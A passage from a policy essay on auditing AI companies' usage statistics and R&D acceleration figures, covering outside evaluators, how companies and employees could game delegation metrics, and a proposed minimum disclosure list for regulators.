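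METR has, however, checked a related figure, which is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

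An auditor with similar access to usage statistics could tell readers how much a published figure depends on the prompt used to produce it. If a company reported 45 percent automation, for example, the auditor could disclose that other reasonable prompts had given figures between 35 and 55 percent. Readers might still be unable to check the auditor's findings themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

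In September, Anthropic published an estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development, and 春夏冬 reports that outside evaluators were to verify measurements of this kind. Such a check may come closer to showing whether AI is displacing human judgment, because the estimate concerns who leads the work, though only among Anthropic's own staff.

Critics doubt that these arrangements give outsiders enough power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is socially too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors appear to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects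 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Talking to employees would matter in a usage audit too, because an auditor may need to ask why the company changed a category or dropped a product. One of Transluce's terms would also be worth copying. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

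Governments may soon have a chance to ask for audits of usage statistics. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### When the measure becomes a target

Suppose a legislature announces that it will tax or restrict AI products with high delegation shares. A company could respond by having its assistant ask "Does this order look right?" before it finishes a ranking. Nearly all users click yes. The classifier used to label 450 of every 1,000 conversations as delegation, but it now labels 150 of those as collaboration because they contain an extra exchange. The published share falls from 45 to 30 percent, although the AI still makes the same decisions.

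The company may have added the click to catch mistakes, and some users may stop and think before clicking, but the delegation share alone can't show whether they do. Companies often release a feature to some accounts before others, so the two groups can be compared over the same weeks. If accounts with the click have a lower delegation share but their users change the AI's choices no more often than other users, the click has probably affected the labels more than the decisions. A regulator could ask for this comparison whenever a product change coincides with a jump in the figures.

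Employees can distort the figures too. Urwin reports that some employers consider how often staff use AI when reviewing their performance, which has encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. If an employee has an agent write a report and then writes it again herself, she increases the delegation share without giving up any decision.

Companies could overstate or understate AI's role in the layoffs they report. Horsford argues that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out", which implies that they blame it for job losses with other causes. If a law attached bad publicity to AI-related layoffs, companies would have a reason to blame something else, and the reported count could fall even if AI was replacing more people.

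A regulator could write several hundred test conversations and have the company run its current classifier on them. The company would find it harder to tune its product or classifier to conversations it hasn't seen. Some of the conversations should come in pairs that are identical except for a confirmation click. If the click changes the label in many pairs, the regulator will know that a fall in measured delegation after the company adds such a feature may not mean that users are delegating less. The regulator would need new conversations for each test, since the company would have seen the old ones.

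### A minimum disclosure list

A public body should ask for the following with every release:

- Unit: whether the figures count messages, conversations, sessions or clusters, and how many of each the sample contains.
- Sampling frame: the products, account types, countries and dates covered, with an estimate of how much of the company's traffic is missing, including customers whose data it doesn't keep.
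- Classifier version: the model and the full prompt, including the definition of every label.
- Error rates: sensitivity and specificity for each important label, measured against people who worked without seeing the classifier's answers, and how often those people agreed with each other.
- Suppression rules: the minimum group sizes, and one combined total for everything that fell below them.
- Breaks in series: every change to the classifier, the accounts covered or the product's default settings, with the old data relabelled where the company still has them.
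- Results by channel: separate figures for chat, agents and the API, with any combined figure shown beside them.
- Outside recheck: the results of having people from outside the company label a random sample again, and a list of any access that the company refused them.

A company can publish the first seven items without letting outsiders see anyone's conversations, so it doesn't need to wait for a new law. The recheck is harder because people from outside the company have to read real chats. A national statistics office could host it, since its staff already handle confidential records about people and businesses. With 400 conversations from each channel, two of its employees could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the published label is right. If contracts or privacy law rule that out, the office could test the classifier on conversations it invents, but this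 wouldn't test the sample.
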